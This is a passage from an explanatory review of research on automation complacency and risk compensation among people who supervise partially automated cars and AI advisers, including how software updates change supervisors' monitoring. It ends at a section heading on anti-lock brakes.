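# Complacency and risk compensation when people monitor automated and AI-assisted systems that have been updated

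## What a human supervisor does and what an update changes

Many automated systems are safe only while a person, the supervisor, watches them and steps in when they err. For example, a driver watches a car that steers itself along a motorway, and a doctor checks a diagnostic program's advice before acting on it. Supervisors learn where their system goes wrong and make up for it, often without thinking much about it. But the manufacturer keeps changing the software, mostly for the better, and what the supervisor has learned may no longer apply. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, describe two problems that might follow. Automation complacency is monitoring a system less than its actual reliability warrants. Risk compensation is behaving less cautiously because the risk seems lower, which cancels some or all of a safety gain.

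### The driver's duty under partial automation

The best evidence comes from cars with partial automation, in which the system steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching. SAE International, an engineering society, rates driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full), and partial automation is Level 2. The British Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies, lists Tesla's Autopilot, Ford's BlueCruise and General Motors' Super Cruise among its examples. These systems typically work in free-flowing traffic on motorway-type roads in fair weather, according to the society's magazine, SAE Update (2022).

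*SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (SAE Update, 2022), a one-page chart, includes the instruction "You must constantly supervise these support features" for drivers using systems below Level 3. The driver counts as driving even with both feet off the pedals and both hands off the wheel. Drivers may stop supervising only from Level 3 upwards, and at Level 3 only under certain conditions and while ready to take over again.

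The law in many countries takes the same position. Under *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN Economic Commission for Europe's approval rules for such cars, the driver always remains responsible. The commission acknowledges that a car that changes lanes or turns by itself may not obey every country's traffic rules, and it relies on the driver to stay involved and correct for this. The car must also check that the driver is engaged by monitoring whether their hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. These checks detect only physical signs, so they can miss a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else.

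### System limits and silent failures

A driver using partial automation can face two kinds of problems. At a system limit, the system cannot handle the situation and alerts the driver, usually with a request to take over. In a silent failure, the system handles the situation wrongly without warning, while its display still shows it as active.

UNECE has rules for both. A car must aim to detect the boundaries of its own design, inform the driver with some lead time as it approaches one, and go into stand-by with an immediate notice once it has crossed one. If there is a declared boundary that the car cannot detect, the manufacturer has to document it and convince the approval authority that the gap does not affect safe operation. So regulators know that some boundaries will arrive unannounced. (The wording may change: GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists an April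 2026 proposal to amend the paragraphs on system boundaries.)

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, attribute silent failures to malfunctions, limitations the system cannot recognise, and objects it misclassifies or overlooks, as when a Tesla failed to identify a truck in a 2016 crash. In their driving simulator, they gave the automated steering a constant bias partway through a bend, so that the car began to drift towards the edge of the road without any alert. This could happen on a real road if the car lost track of one lane boundary and followed another marking instead. According to their summary of earlier laboratory work, drivers responded within one or two seconds when the need to steer was obvious, though their steering could take considerably longer to settle.

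When the system reaches a limit, it signals the driver, who only has to act, but in a silent failure the driver must first notice that something is wrong. Drivers also learn limits more easily, because each signal shows them where the limit is. They may not remember a silent failure that ends harmlessly.

A driver commuting in a Volvo S90 may use Pilot Assist, Volvo's partial automation. A camera detects the painted lines on both sides of the lane, and the system tries to keep the car midway between them. At some motorway exits one line is missing, so the system cannot find the middle, and it stops steering but still controls speed. The steering-wheel symbol on the display turns from green to grey. The wheel may also vibrate slightly, according to Volvo Cars' *Pilot Assist*, a page of the owner's manual. The driver gets no advance notice, and Volvo Cars' *Tips for using Pilot Assist* warns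 that the assistance can switch off and on at any time. This still counts as a system limit, since the car shows the change, if only barely. A driver watching the road may first notice it through the steering wheel.

The same car can also fail without alerting the driver. Volvo Cars warns that the system may mistake high kerbs, roadside barriers or traffic cones for lane markings, and that the car could hit them as a result.

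### Three forms of compensation

After a few weeks, our commuter knows which exits the system handles badly and takes over the steering before each one. This is compensation, which is anything a supervisor does to make up for a known weakness of the system. Compensation takes three forms, and the commuter is using the second.

A supervisor can watch more closely. Researchers from TU Dresden and DEKRA, a German vehicle-inspection company, tested 36 people on a track in four takeover situations (TU Dresden, 2022). DEKRA reports that people spent 35 per cent of a ten-minute period monitoring the drive, rising to around 44 per cent after a takeover request and 54 per cent after a "silent error". Unlike Level 2 drivers, these people were free to do other things while the car drove, so the percentages do not apply to Level 2 drivers, though they probably also monitor more after such events.

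A supervisor can also intervene before the system fails. Safety drivers in test vehicles do this as their job. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a qualitative study by Chu and colleagues of 26 such drivers. Because the software left them little choice, the drivers steered and braked in anticipation, took over early and relied heavily on tips from their peers.

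The last form is not engaging the system at all in certain places. Volvo Cars recommends this for roads with worn, missing or crossing lane lines, for places where lanes split or merge, and for off-ramps. The commuter could press one button before the exit to switch to adaptive cruise control, which maintains speed and following distance but leaves all the steering to the driver.

All three depend on the driver's mental model of what the system does and where it fails. Mukherjee and colleagues, drawing on the sociologist Jack Stilgoe, point out that these workarounds also hide flaws from manufacturers and regulators. If every commuter takes over before the bad exits, no crash happens there, and the accident record makes the old version look safer than the software would have been on its own, which affects any comparison with the next version.

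### Four kinds of update

From the supervisor's side, updates fall into four kinds.

Some remove a known weakness. In June 2017 a Volvo dealership updated two S90s during routine maintenance, and afterwards the steering held on at exits without lane lines where it had previously dropped out. It also held on in tunnels and through curves. The two cars belonged to a field trial by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, and this is the update that the commuter's car receives. (The update is real and the commuter is invented. Nobody in the trial drove both versions.)

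Other updates extend the system to new situations. Carmakers already sell partial automation that changes lanes or gets through intersections with traffic lights. After such an update, the driver's old habits remain correct in the old situations but don't help in the new ones, where the driver has to learn the system's weaknesses from scratch.

Other updates introduce errors in new places. A regression is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) gives the example of a doctor who has worked with an AI adviser for a year and has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. If a retrained version is more accurate overall but errs on some of those patients, she will still follow its advice because the old version was reliable on them, and the pair may do worse than before. The paper proposes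 adding a term to the quantity that training minimises, which penalises the new version for errors where users have learned to trust the old one.

The fourth kind of update changes only the alerts, attention checks or lockouts that keep the supervisor engaged. The two Volvos got something close to this in July 2018. The reminder to hold the wheel gained a picture of two hands, a colour change from amber to red, and increasingly insistent tones. As far as anyone documented, the cars' ability to steer past an exit did not change.

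Real updates sometimes combine more than one kind of change. Volvo representatives told Reagan and colleagues that the updates had also let drivers add more manual steering before the lane centring disengaged, which was meant to keep them involved. Retraining a model can easily remove one weakness and introduce another in the same release.

Drivers often cannot tell which kind of update they have received, or whether they have received one at all. In the Volvo trial, nobody had asked for the updates. The dealership's paperwork confirmed that the car had been updated but gave little detail about what had changed. The researchers found out because a colleague who knew both cars drove about 60 miles over a familiar route and noticed that the steering assistance stayed on almost throughout. For the 2018 update, Volvo's page for American owners described only the new behaviour, while the Canadian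 page set old and new side by side. Researchers have started to study this problem directly. Gaspar, Carney and Mason, in *A Network Analysis Approach to Quantifying Changes in ADAS from Over-the-Air Updates*, try to measure how much an update alters a driver-assistance system, which could help decide when owners need fresh instruction.

### What the driver at the exit should do, and probably will do

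If nobody tells the commuter about the update, what they learn about it depends on how they had been compensating. A driver who had only been watching more closely at the exits will see the symbol stay green. A driver who takes over early, or switches the steering off beforehand, will see nothing new, because the system isn't steering at the exits. That driver may spend months compensating for a weakness that no longer exists, which is slightly less comfortable but otherwise harmless.

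Suppose instead that the commuter does notice. Some relaxation is then reasonable, because if the steering does hold at these exits, taking over at every one is wasted effort. But the commuter does not yet know how often it holds, or whether it always follows the right line. Before the update, the car stopped steering at a missing line and showed that it had. The update may have replaced that frequent system limit with a rare silent failure, in which the car follows the wrong marking into the exit while the symbol stays green.

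The sensible course is to let the system steer past the exits, but to keep both hands on the wheel and watch as closely there as before until there is enough experience to judge it. That takes more experience than most people would guess. A system that still failed at random at one exit in twenty would have a more than one-in-three chance of passing twenty in a row without a fault. Three or four smooth weeks on a quiet route are therefore weak evidence that the problem is fixed.

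Few drivers seem likely to be so patient. UNECE expects that the better the system, the more drivers will come to trust it and the less they will supervise it over time, to the point where some confuse it with full automation. The Department for Transport likewise found that familiarity generally raised trust, and that drivers frequently overestimated what their cars could handle. The commuter may also conclude from how the car handles exits that it can now cope with roadworks and lane splits, and relax there too.

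### The question, and two things that look alike

The effect on safety depends on how many errors get through, which is the number the system makes multiplied by the miss probability, the chance that the supervisor fails to catch an error in time. If the old steering failed at 100 exits and the driver missed 2 per cent of the failures, two got through. If the new steering fails at only 10 exits over the same distance but the driver misses 20 per cent of the failures, two still get through, and the update has brought no gain. The central question is whether, when an update makes a system more reliable, supervisors reduce their compensation by more than the remaining errors warrant, and if so, whether the miss probability rises enough to cancel the improvement.

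The effects of experience have to be separated from the effects of an update, although the two can look identical from outside. With experience, a driver in the third month watches less than in the first week, even though the software is the same. An update changes the system itself, and behaviour may change as a result. Most studies address only experience. A typical one is the AAA Foundation's *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models of ADAS Technology*, in which researchers questioned new owners of cars with adaptive cruise control at intervals over six months to see how their understanding developed with use.

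To isolate the effect of an update, a study would need to follow the same drivers from the old version to the new one and compare them with drivers who keep the old version over the same weeks. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) calls for long-term trials that include changes in capability and record software versions, so that researchers can trace any decline in a driver's readiness to its cause. Carmakers complicate such studies by changing the cars on their own schedule, sometimes during an experiment.

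Without such trials, applying the experience studies to updates requires assuming that people respond to a better system much as they respond to a familiar one. That assumption could be wrong in either direction. A visible improvement might make drivers lose vigilance faster, because it gives them a reason to relax. Or an update might interrupt the loss of vigilance, if the car behaves oddly enough at first that the driver watches it more closely.

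## Automation complacency: what it is and how it is measured

To call the commuter in the Volvo complacent, we need to know both how much they watch the steering and how much they should watch it, given its reliability. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents, which traced complacency to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". It is hard to judge whether such an assumption is unjustified, because a pilot who checks an instrument once an hour may be careless or may be right, depending on how often the instrument fails and what happens when it does.

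### What else makes people miss failures

People who watch for rare events get worse at spotting them the longer they watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it can occur without automation, for example when someone searches X-ray images of baggage by eye. In laboratory tests, usually only 2 to 5 per cent of events need to be reported, according to Grier (2003), and the share may be lower in real work. The decrement is a loss of the ability to sustain attention, whereas a complacent supervisor may still have plenty of attention but direct it elsewhere.

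Automation bias is following a machine's advice when the advice is wrong. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish it from complacency by the kind of error the machine makes. A doctor who agrees when a diagnostic program marks a harmless shadow as a tumour shows automation bias, while one who relies on the program and overlooks a real tumour it failed to mark shows complacency. Many researchers, however, count both cases as automation bias.

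*Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), an overview of the driving research, notes that many papers use "complacency" and "overtrust" for the same thing. It helps to distinguish them, because trust is an attitude, monitoring is a behavior, and the two can differ. A driver may trust the car completely and still watch the road out of habit or fear of a fine, and a driver who distrusts it may look away because a child is crying in the back seat.

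A driver who looks away to see to a crying child is distracted, which also happens in cars with no automation. If the driver would have looked away for as long even when expecting the system to fail, the system's reliability did not affect the glance. If they looked away because the drive seemed safer, the glance may also count as risk compensation.

### The experiment of Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh

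Pilots and accident investigators had talked about complacency for years before anyone clearly measured its effects. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) claimed to be the first to do so. The 1992 report, written for the US Navy, evidently describes the same experiment in more detail.

Twenty-four adults worked at a simplified flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two main tanks at a set level. A computer handled the third task, which was to monitor four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a pointer shifted unpredictably from its normal position. Usually the computer caught the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected it within four seconds. Sometimes it missed the fault and a green "OK" light stayed on. In these silent failures, the person had to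 notice the pointer and press the right key within ten seconds, after which the fault cleared by itself.

The researchers varied how reliable the computer was. In the constant condition, it caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5 per cent) for half the people and 9 of 16 (about 56 per cent) for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel but also to supervise the automation, because it was not completely reliable.

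The prediction came from the psychologist Ellen Langer's argument that people form a view of a device when they first use it and that routine then makes that view harder to change. If she was right, people would make up their minds too early about a computer that always performs the same way, but not about one whose performance keeps changing.

The results supported this. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the variable group caught significantly more of the failures in each of the next eleven blocks. Its detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. (The 1993 paper reports that detection became substantially worse at about 20 minutes.) For the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off, so participants had to handle all sixteen faults in each block themselves. The constant group improved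 but still did worse than the variable group.

Another result relevant to updates is that the level of reliability made no significant difference within the constant group. People whose computer missed seven faults per block caught about as large a share of those faults as people whose computer missed two, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. The whole experiment had only 24 people, so a modest difference could easily have gone undetected, but the result doesn't support the idea that people monitor a more reliable system less well. Monitoring seemed to suffer when reliability stayed constant, whether it was high or low.

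The experiment also found that frequent change kept people alert. Nobody in it received an update, but the variable group came closer to that than most people in this literature, since their system improved or worsened every ten minutes. This gives little reassurance about updates, because a real update typically improves the system once and then leaves it unchanged for months. After the first few drives, the commuter is in much the same position as the constant group.

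### Why it took more than one task

In a further experiment, the same researchers removed the joystick and fuel tasks, so people only had to monitor the gauges. Detection was then very efficient, and it made no difference whether the computer's reliability was constant or variable.

The likely explanation is that people with nothing else to do gain nothing by looking away from the gauges. When they also have to track a target with a joystick, the target drifts while they check the gauges, so they have to decide how often to check, and their opinion of the automation affects that decision. The vigilance decrement is an unlikely explanation, because it is best known from single, dull monitoring tasks like the one these people did well.

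Partial automation combines the two cases for a driver. The driver's only official task is to watch, but a phone, a passenger or the driver's own thoughts can compete for attention, much as the joystick task did.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, explains complacency mainly in terms of attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The review found it in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice does not remove it. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias draws on similar processes. In both cases, the person either doesn't look at the information that would have exposed the error or looks without taking it in. The review also describes a feedback loop in which a supervisor who monitors less usually sees no consequences, because most of the time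 nothing is wrong, and each uneventful period makes it easier to monitor even less.

There is some direct evidence for the loop, in which missing a failure can strengthen the confidence that may have helped to cause the miss. In *Near-Perfect Automation*, 73 people monitored three search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation overlooked one target and raised one false alarm but made no other mistakes. Only 34 per cent of people caught the overlooked target, while 67 per cent caught the false alarm. Trust in the system rose among people who failed to notice the mistakes and fell among those who noticed them.

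Later work has mostly supported the importance of workload, but has given less support to the idea that reliability itself drives complacency. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three displays at once, which were right 70, 85 and 95 per cent of the time. They caught fewer failures when the workload was high. Their detection rate varied little with the displays' reliability, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention about equally among the displays, as if they trusted or distrusted the whole set together. They failed to notice the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, probably because only a false alarm draws attention to itself.

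*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* adds support from a computer simulation. Its network of simple connected units reproduces the basic effect, the benefit of variable reliability, and the effect of handing control back to the person now and then. Since a network can reproduce these effects, self-satisfaction is perhaps not necessary to explain complacency, though the model cannot show that people work the same way.

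### The objection from optimal sampling

Singh, Tiwari and Singh, who ran a later experiment with 120 people, define complacency as "inability to detect an automation malfunction". Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this way of thinking. People with several things to watch cannot look at all of them all the time, so even an ideal observer would sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure happens. A missed failure is therefore not enough to show complacency. There must also be evidence that the person looked less often than an ideal observer would have.

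A small calculation makes the force of this clear. Suppose each glance at a system costs the supervisor 1 point, because it takes attention from other work, and each second that a failure goes unnoticed costs 2 points. A supervisor who looks every T seconds pays for 3,600/T glances an hour. On average a failure begins halfway between two glances, so the supervisor notices it T/2 seconds late, at a cost of T points. With f failures an hour, the total hourly cost is

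3,600/T + f × T

and it is lowest when T = 60/√f seconds.

| How often the system fails | Best interval between glances | Glances per hour | Average delay in noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times an hour | 30 seconds | 120 | 15 seconds |
| Once an hour | 1 minute | 60 | 30 seconds |
| Once in 25 hours | 5 minutes | 12 | 2.5 minutes |

Suppose an experimenter scores a failure as missed if nobody notices it within a minute. The ideal observers in the first two rows catch every failure, while the one in the last row catches only one in five. That observer would look very complacent despite doing exactly the right thing. By continuing to look every 30 seconds, the same observer would lose about 121 points an hour instead of 24.

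Failures are a hundred times rarer in the last row than in the first, and the total time the system spends in an unnoticed failure falls from 60 seconds an hour to 6. Under these assumptions, an ideal supervisor gives up part of the gain from better automation but keeps most of it.

The optimal rate of checking does not have to fall every time reliability improves. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* concluded that the best strategy for a multi-task flight simulation was the same whatever the reliability of the automation. That can happen when an unnoticed fault clears by itself after ten seconds, as it did in the 1992 report. Looking half as often then catches half as many faults, so the best strategy is either to look every ten seconds or not to look at all, and a moderate change in reliability may not change which is better.

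Applying the same model to earlier data produced mixed results. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But they became more efficient over time, which the model's developers consider inconsistent with complacency, since complacency should worsen as confidence grows. Their monitoring seems to have been poor, but the reason is disputed.

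One result of the original experiment suggests that the constant group was not allocating its attention sensibly. If these people had been saving attention for the manual tasks, the joystick and the fuel, they should have done better at them than the variable group. The two groups did equally well on both, so the variable group caught more failures without doing noticeably worse on the manual tasks, although the experiment was small and could have missed a slight difference.

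### Comparing what people checked with what they needed to check

A more general solution is to measure the checking itself. The experimenter first identifies the information a person needs to verify the machine's output, then records which of it the person looks at. Suppose an aid reports a leaking valve in a simulated plant, and confirming this takes three readings. Someone who opens one reading and accepts the diagnosis has done a third of the necessary checking. This is true even if the diagnosis is right, so the researcher can measure complacency on every trial without waiting for a failure. Parasuraman and Manzey give considerable weight to studies of this kind.

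Eye tracking extends the method to tasks where people don't have to click anything. In *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, people guided a convoy of three vehicles with help from a route-planning program that sometimes gave bad advice. The researchers wanted to know whether people who accepted bad advice had failed to look at the relevant information, which would be complacent, or had looked and drawn the wrong conclusion, which would not. Alberdi (2009) had argued that complacency often seems the natural explanation for errors that may actually come from the ordinary difficulty of deciding under uncertainty.

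The reply is good but doesn't fully answer the objection. Information needed to verify a diagnosis may not be worth the time it takes to collect. If the valve diagnosis is right 999 times in 1,000 and a mistake does little harm, an ideal observer would skip some of the readings. So the experimenter still has to decide how much weight to give errors and attention. The experimenter can set these weights in the laboratory, but determining them on the road is much harder. *Multitasking in Driving as Optimal Adaptation* (Jokinen, 2021) models a driver who divides attention as well as anyone could, given human limits and uncertainty about whatever the driver isn't looking at. A model like that could in principle serve as the benchmark.

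### The measures and their blind spots

Most studies do not compute an optimum. They record something simpler, and how far the record bears on complacency depends on what it is.

The detection rate is the share of failures that people catch, or one minus the miss probability. It is the measure closest to what matters for safety, but it doesn't show why people missed the other failures, and a precise estimate requires many failures. Real systems fail rarely, so experimenters tend to use systems that fail far more often. For example, the "high" reliability in the 1992 report was 87.5 per cent, which would be intolerable in a car.

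Measuring reaction time requires fewer failures than measuring detection rate, because each response gives a graded result. But reaction time is usually recorded only for the failures that people caught. In the 1992 report, it did not differ with reliability, although detection rates differed widely, so reaction times alone would not have revealed the problem.

Some experimenters let the automation run perfectly for a while and then introduce a single failure. Wickens and colleagues used this design, with advice that was suddenly either wrong or missing. People typically respond worse to the first failure than to later ones, because after seeing one failure they expect another. This is known as the first-failure effect. The design is probably the most realistic test of a system that works nearly all the time. But each person can be surprised only once, so a first-failure study produces one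 result per participant, as with the 34 per cent figure in *Near-Perfect Automation*, and cannot show whether a given person is reliably inattentive or was unlucky. Averaging the first failure with many later ones hides the effect and makes supervisors look better than they would be in practice.

In driving studies, the usual measure of complacency is the share of time that drivers spend with their eyes off the road. Researchers can record it without waiting for the automation to fail, so they can collect it from ordinary drivers over many months. But drivers with the same share can run very different risks. Over one minute, a driver who looks away twelve times for 1.5 seconds and a driver who looks away twice for 9 seconds both have their eyes off the road 30 per cent of the time. At 110 kilometres an hour, the first travels about 46 metres during each glance and the second about 275 metres,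 which is far enough for a car to drift out of its lane. Researchers therefore also record the duration of single glances, particularly the longest ones. Neither measure shows what the driver is thinking about or whether a glance was badly timed. A two-second glance is riskier just before a junction than on an empty, straight road.

Researchers use two kinds of secondary task. They can record what people choose to do while the automation runs, such as texting, which shows how free people feel to turn their attention away from it. Or they can impose a task and measure how well people do it, assuming that a better score means more attention taken from the automation. The joystick and fuel scores were used partly for this purpose. However, an imposed task creates some of the competition for attention that it measures, and the gauge experiment showed that this competition can bring out complacency.

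Trust questionnaires are easy to administer, and their scores change readily with experience. *Trust in automated vehicles* describes a road study in which 15 people drove with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and was stable from the fifth. According to the same overview, however, trust measures often lack objectivity, reliability and validity. Even a perfect questionnaire would measure only an attitude, so researchers have to check separately whether that attitude is reflected in behaviour. Sometimes it is, as in *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, a simulator study of 34 people at Level 3, where those with higher trust looked longer and more often at displays inside the car. But a high trust score is not a sign of complacency if the system deserves that trust.

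### A supervisor who watches little and is right

The supervisor in the last row of the table, who looks every five minutes at a system that fails once in 25 hours, is not complacent. They monitor as much as the system's reliability warrants, given the effort of looking and the consequences of a failure. They would still do badly on nearly every measure above, because they would catch few failures quickly, spend most of their time looking elsewhere and probably report high trust.

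The penalty for missing a failure matters as much as the failure rate. If the penalty for each second a failure goes unnoticed rises from 2 points to 20,000, the best interval between checks for the same system shrinks from five minutes to three seconds. Driving on a motorway is much closer to the second case, so a low failure rate is a poor excuse for a driver to check rarely. Some of the harm from a crash also falls on other people, so a driver who weighs only their own comfort and safety will set the penalty too low.

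As with the motorway exits, seeing no failures for a while is weak evidence of how rarely the system fails. It is weaker still for someone who checks only every five minutes, because they would miss some failures, particularly ones that correct themselves. They may therefore think the system is more reliable than it is, though they could still be monitoring it the right amount by luck.

An update can make a supervisor complacent without any change in the supervisor's behavior. If a new version brings a regression and fails four times an hour, the best interval between checks drops to 30 seconds, and a person who still checks every five minutes is now complacent. An improvement can also mean that a supervisor who used to check too rarely now checks often enough. So when people watch less after an update, we cannot call it complacency without knowing how reliable the new version is in the situations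 they face and how serious a missed failure there would be.

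## Risk compensation: what it is and how strong it is

Risk compensation is the theory that people "use up" additional safety through riskier actions, as James Hedlund described it in a lecture on injury prevention in 2000. For example, if the steering in an updated Volvo feels so steady that a commuter begins to set the cruise control at 125 kilometres an hour instead of 110, the commuter gives up part of the safety that the update added to get home sooner. This can happen even if the commuter watches the road as carefully as ever.

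Risk compensation is easy to confuse with the way the commuter used to compensate at the exits. The commuter took over early to make up for safety the system lacked, whereas risk compensation means taking less care because the system has become safer. The two are connected because a driver who has been making up for a weakness has an obvious precaution to drop once the weakness is gone.

### Homeostasis, adaptation and complacency

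Risk compensation is one kind of behavioural adaptation, which is any change in behaviour that follows a change to a system and that the designers did not intend. Vrolix (2006) notes in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that behavioural adaptation includes changes for the better, although researchers mostly study changes for the worse.

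Risk homeostasis is a much stronger claim than risk compensation. It holds that people adjust their behaviour until they are back at the level of risk they are willing to accept, so that in the long run the whole gain disappears. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, which tested whether people stand nearer to someone in a mask, distinguishes the two ideas. In risk compensation, something that lowers the actual danger leads people to behave in a way that raises it. Homeostasis is a psychological mechanism that might explain this, and it concerns the risk that people perceive. If drivers speed up after an update, that is evidence of compensation, but it doesn't show that they are returning to a fixed level of risk. In the mask study people did come closer, but the compensation was "at best partial".

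Complacency is a shortfall in monitoring that the person may be unaware of, whereas risk compensation starts from a belief about risk and may be deliberate, even reasonable. The economists Crandall and Graham, whom Vrolix cites, argued that a driver who goes faster in a safer car is simply responding to the lower risk of harm.

One way to distinguish risk compensation from complacency is by how people respond when they learn how often the system really fails. A driver who sped up because the car seemed safer would have a reason to slow down again. Information seems to do less to reduce complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues warned everyone in their flight simulation that the automation was imperfect, but the constant-reliability group still missed many failures.

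### Peltzman's argument

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman examined the safety equipment that American regulators had made compulsory in the 1960s, such as seat belts, padded instrument panels and energy-absorbing steering columns. He used accident records from 1947 to 1972 to project what the death rate would have been without the rules. According to Vrolix, he concluded that the rules had not changed the death rate, but that deaths had shifted from drivers towards pedestrians and accidents that damaged only property had increased.

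Peltzman explained this by treating drivers as rational buyers of "driving intensity" (speed, thrills and recklessness), which they get by accepting more risk. In a made-up example, each unit of intensity adds 4 units of risk, and a driver chooses 10 units of intensity, for a total risk of 40. A safety device then halves the risk per unit of intensity to 2. If the driver changed nothing, the total risk would fall to 20. But just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls, the driver goes up to 13 units of intensity, and the total risk is 26. The driver has given up 6 of the 20 units of risk reduction, or 30 per cent, but is still much safer than before.

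A padded dashboard doesn't protect pedestrians, so a driver at 13 units of intensity is more dangerous to them than a driver at 10. This would explain the shift in deaths toward pedestrians that Peltzman reported.

The model does not determine how large the response will be. The driver in the example would have to double their intensity to 20 to cancel the gain completely, and the theory does not require that. Peltzman therefore relied on his data to claim that the whole gain had vanished, and later work weakened that claim. Crandall and Graham extended the series to 1981 and accounted for more influences on the death rate, including the weight of cars and the share of driving on rural roads. They too found signs that pedestrians and cyclists were worse off, but the effect was far too small to offset the lives saved inside the cars.

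### Wilde's target level of risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. In his theory of risk homeostasis, people continually compare the risk they feel with the risk they accept and act to close the gap, much as a thermostat does with temperature. When a safety measure lowers the risk they feel below the level they accept, they take more risk until the two match again. Under this theory, a country's long-run accident rate depends only on how much risk its people accept.

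On Wilde's theory, safety measures work only if they change the level of risk people are willing to accept, so an update that only improved a car's steering would save no lives in the long run. Wilde proposed rewarding people for driving safely or avoiding crashes, and punishing them for driving dangerously or crashing.

The usual example in Wilde's favour is Sweden's switch from driving on the left to the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries immediately fell sharply, supposedly because drivers thought the roads had become more dangerous and took great care. Within a year the accident rate was back at its old level. This is decent evidence that people drive more carefully when they feel less safe, but weaker evidence that they have a fixed target level of risk, because the same thing would happen if people simply relaxed once a scare had passed. Changing sides had not in itself made the roads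 safer, so drivers had no lasting improvement to offset.

The more serious difficulty is measuring the target level of risk. Vrolix reports the Norwegian researcher Rune Elvik's complaint that Wilde does not explain in detail how people set this target or how anyone could measure it. Without a separate measure of the target, the theory is very hard to refute. If deaths fall permanently after a new law, the theory's defenders can always conclude that the law lowered the target.

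The theory also requires people to judge risk accurately. A driver who would have one serious crash in 60 years of driving with the old software and one in 90 years with the new could not feel that difference from behind the wheel. The driver can feel how smoothly the car steers, but this may be misleading. Another theorist, Klebelsberg, distinguished how safe a road is from how safe it feels. Better visibility at a junction can make drivers so confident that they cross it much faster, and accidents may then increase. On this view, an update that feels like a bigger improvement than it is could leave people worse off than before, although Peltzman's fully rational driver would avoid this.

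Some later theories replace the target level of risk with something easier to feel. According to one of these, risk allostasis, drivers try to keep the demands of the task within a range they find comfortable. Klauer, Han and colleagues apply this theory to partial automation in *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*. Because the system makes driving easier, the theory predicts that drivers will feel able to make it harder again by going faster, following more closely or doing something else at the same time.

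Their recordings of ordinary driving fit this prediction. Among 82 people new to partial automation, speeds averaged 4.6 miles an hour higher when the system was active than when it was available but switched off. Among 33 owners with months of experience, the difference was 2.7 miles an hour. As the newcomers spent more hours with the system, they also took on more high-risk secondary tasks, such as texting, but only while it was active. The study examined the effects of experience with partial automation, not of an update. The speeds are also hard to interpret, because drivers may switch the system on when the road is clear and they want to go fast.

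### How much of the gain survives

The longest argument over the size of the offset has been about seat belts. According to Vrolix, a belt reduces a front-seat occupant's chance of death by 40 to 50 per cent, but belt laws have generally saved fewer lives than such figures led people to expect. Many of the researchers she reviews blame riskier driving.

Britain made seat belts compulsory in 1983. Harvey and Durbin examined the monthly casualty figures at Parliament's request and found that casualties among car drivers fell by 23 per cent, while deaths rose by about 8 per cent among pedestrians and 13 per cent among cyclists. This fits Peltzman's prediction, but Harvey and Durbin did not rule out other causes. Other researchers later adjusted for distance travelled, which removed part of the increase. In a further re-analysis, critics of that work estimated that pedestrian and cyclist injuries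 had risen by 7 to 13 per cent.

In the United States, Evans and Graham compared all 50 states from 1975 to 1987 and estimated that belt laws had cut deaths among car occupants by about 8 per cent. This was close to what engineers had predicted, so Evans and Graham rejected risk homeostasis. They did find some offset. In states where police could fine someone for not wearing a belt only after stopping the car for another reason, deaths rose by 9 per cent among pedestrians and 14 per cent among cyclists. Far more Americans die in cars than on bicycles, so belt laws can still save lives overall despite such increases.

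Casualty figures cannot show why deaths rose or fell, so some researchers have observed how people drive. In Newfoundland, researchers recorded driving before and after a seat belt law, with Nova Scotia for comparison. They found no evidence that drivers there went faster or followed more closely once they had to wear belts. But a Dutch motorway experiment by Janssen found that people who did not normally wear a belt drove faster when they had to wear one.

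Studies of bicycle helmets disagree in a similar way. Schleinitz et al. (2018) recorded everyday cycling and found that riders wore a helmet on 56 per cent of trips, more often on longer ones. After allowing for trip length, type of bicycle, age and gender, they found that wearing a helmet made no significant difference to speed. They suggest that people who expect to ride fast put on a helmet for that reason. If so, a simple comparison of riders with and without helmets would show faster riding in helmets even if helmets did not change behaviour. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* reviews earlier work and reports mixed results for both helmets and car safety equipment, including one study in which men rode faster in a helmet and women did not.

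Based on this evidence, risk compensation plausibly offsets some of the safety gain but is unlikely to offset all of it, at least for equipment that protects people in a crash. Estimates range from no offset to most of the gain, depending on the measure and the people involved, so a single typical percentage would be misleading.

### Anti-lock brakes and the Munich taxis

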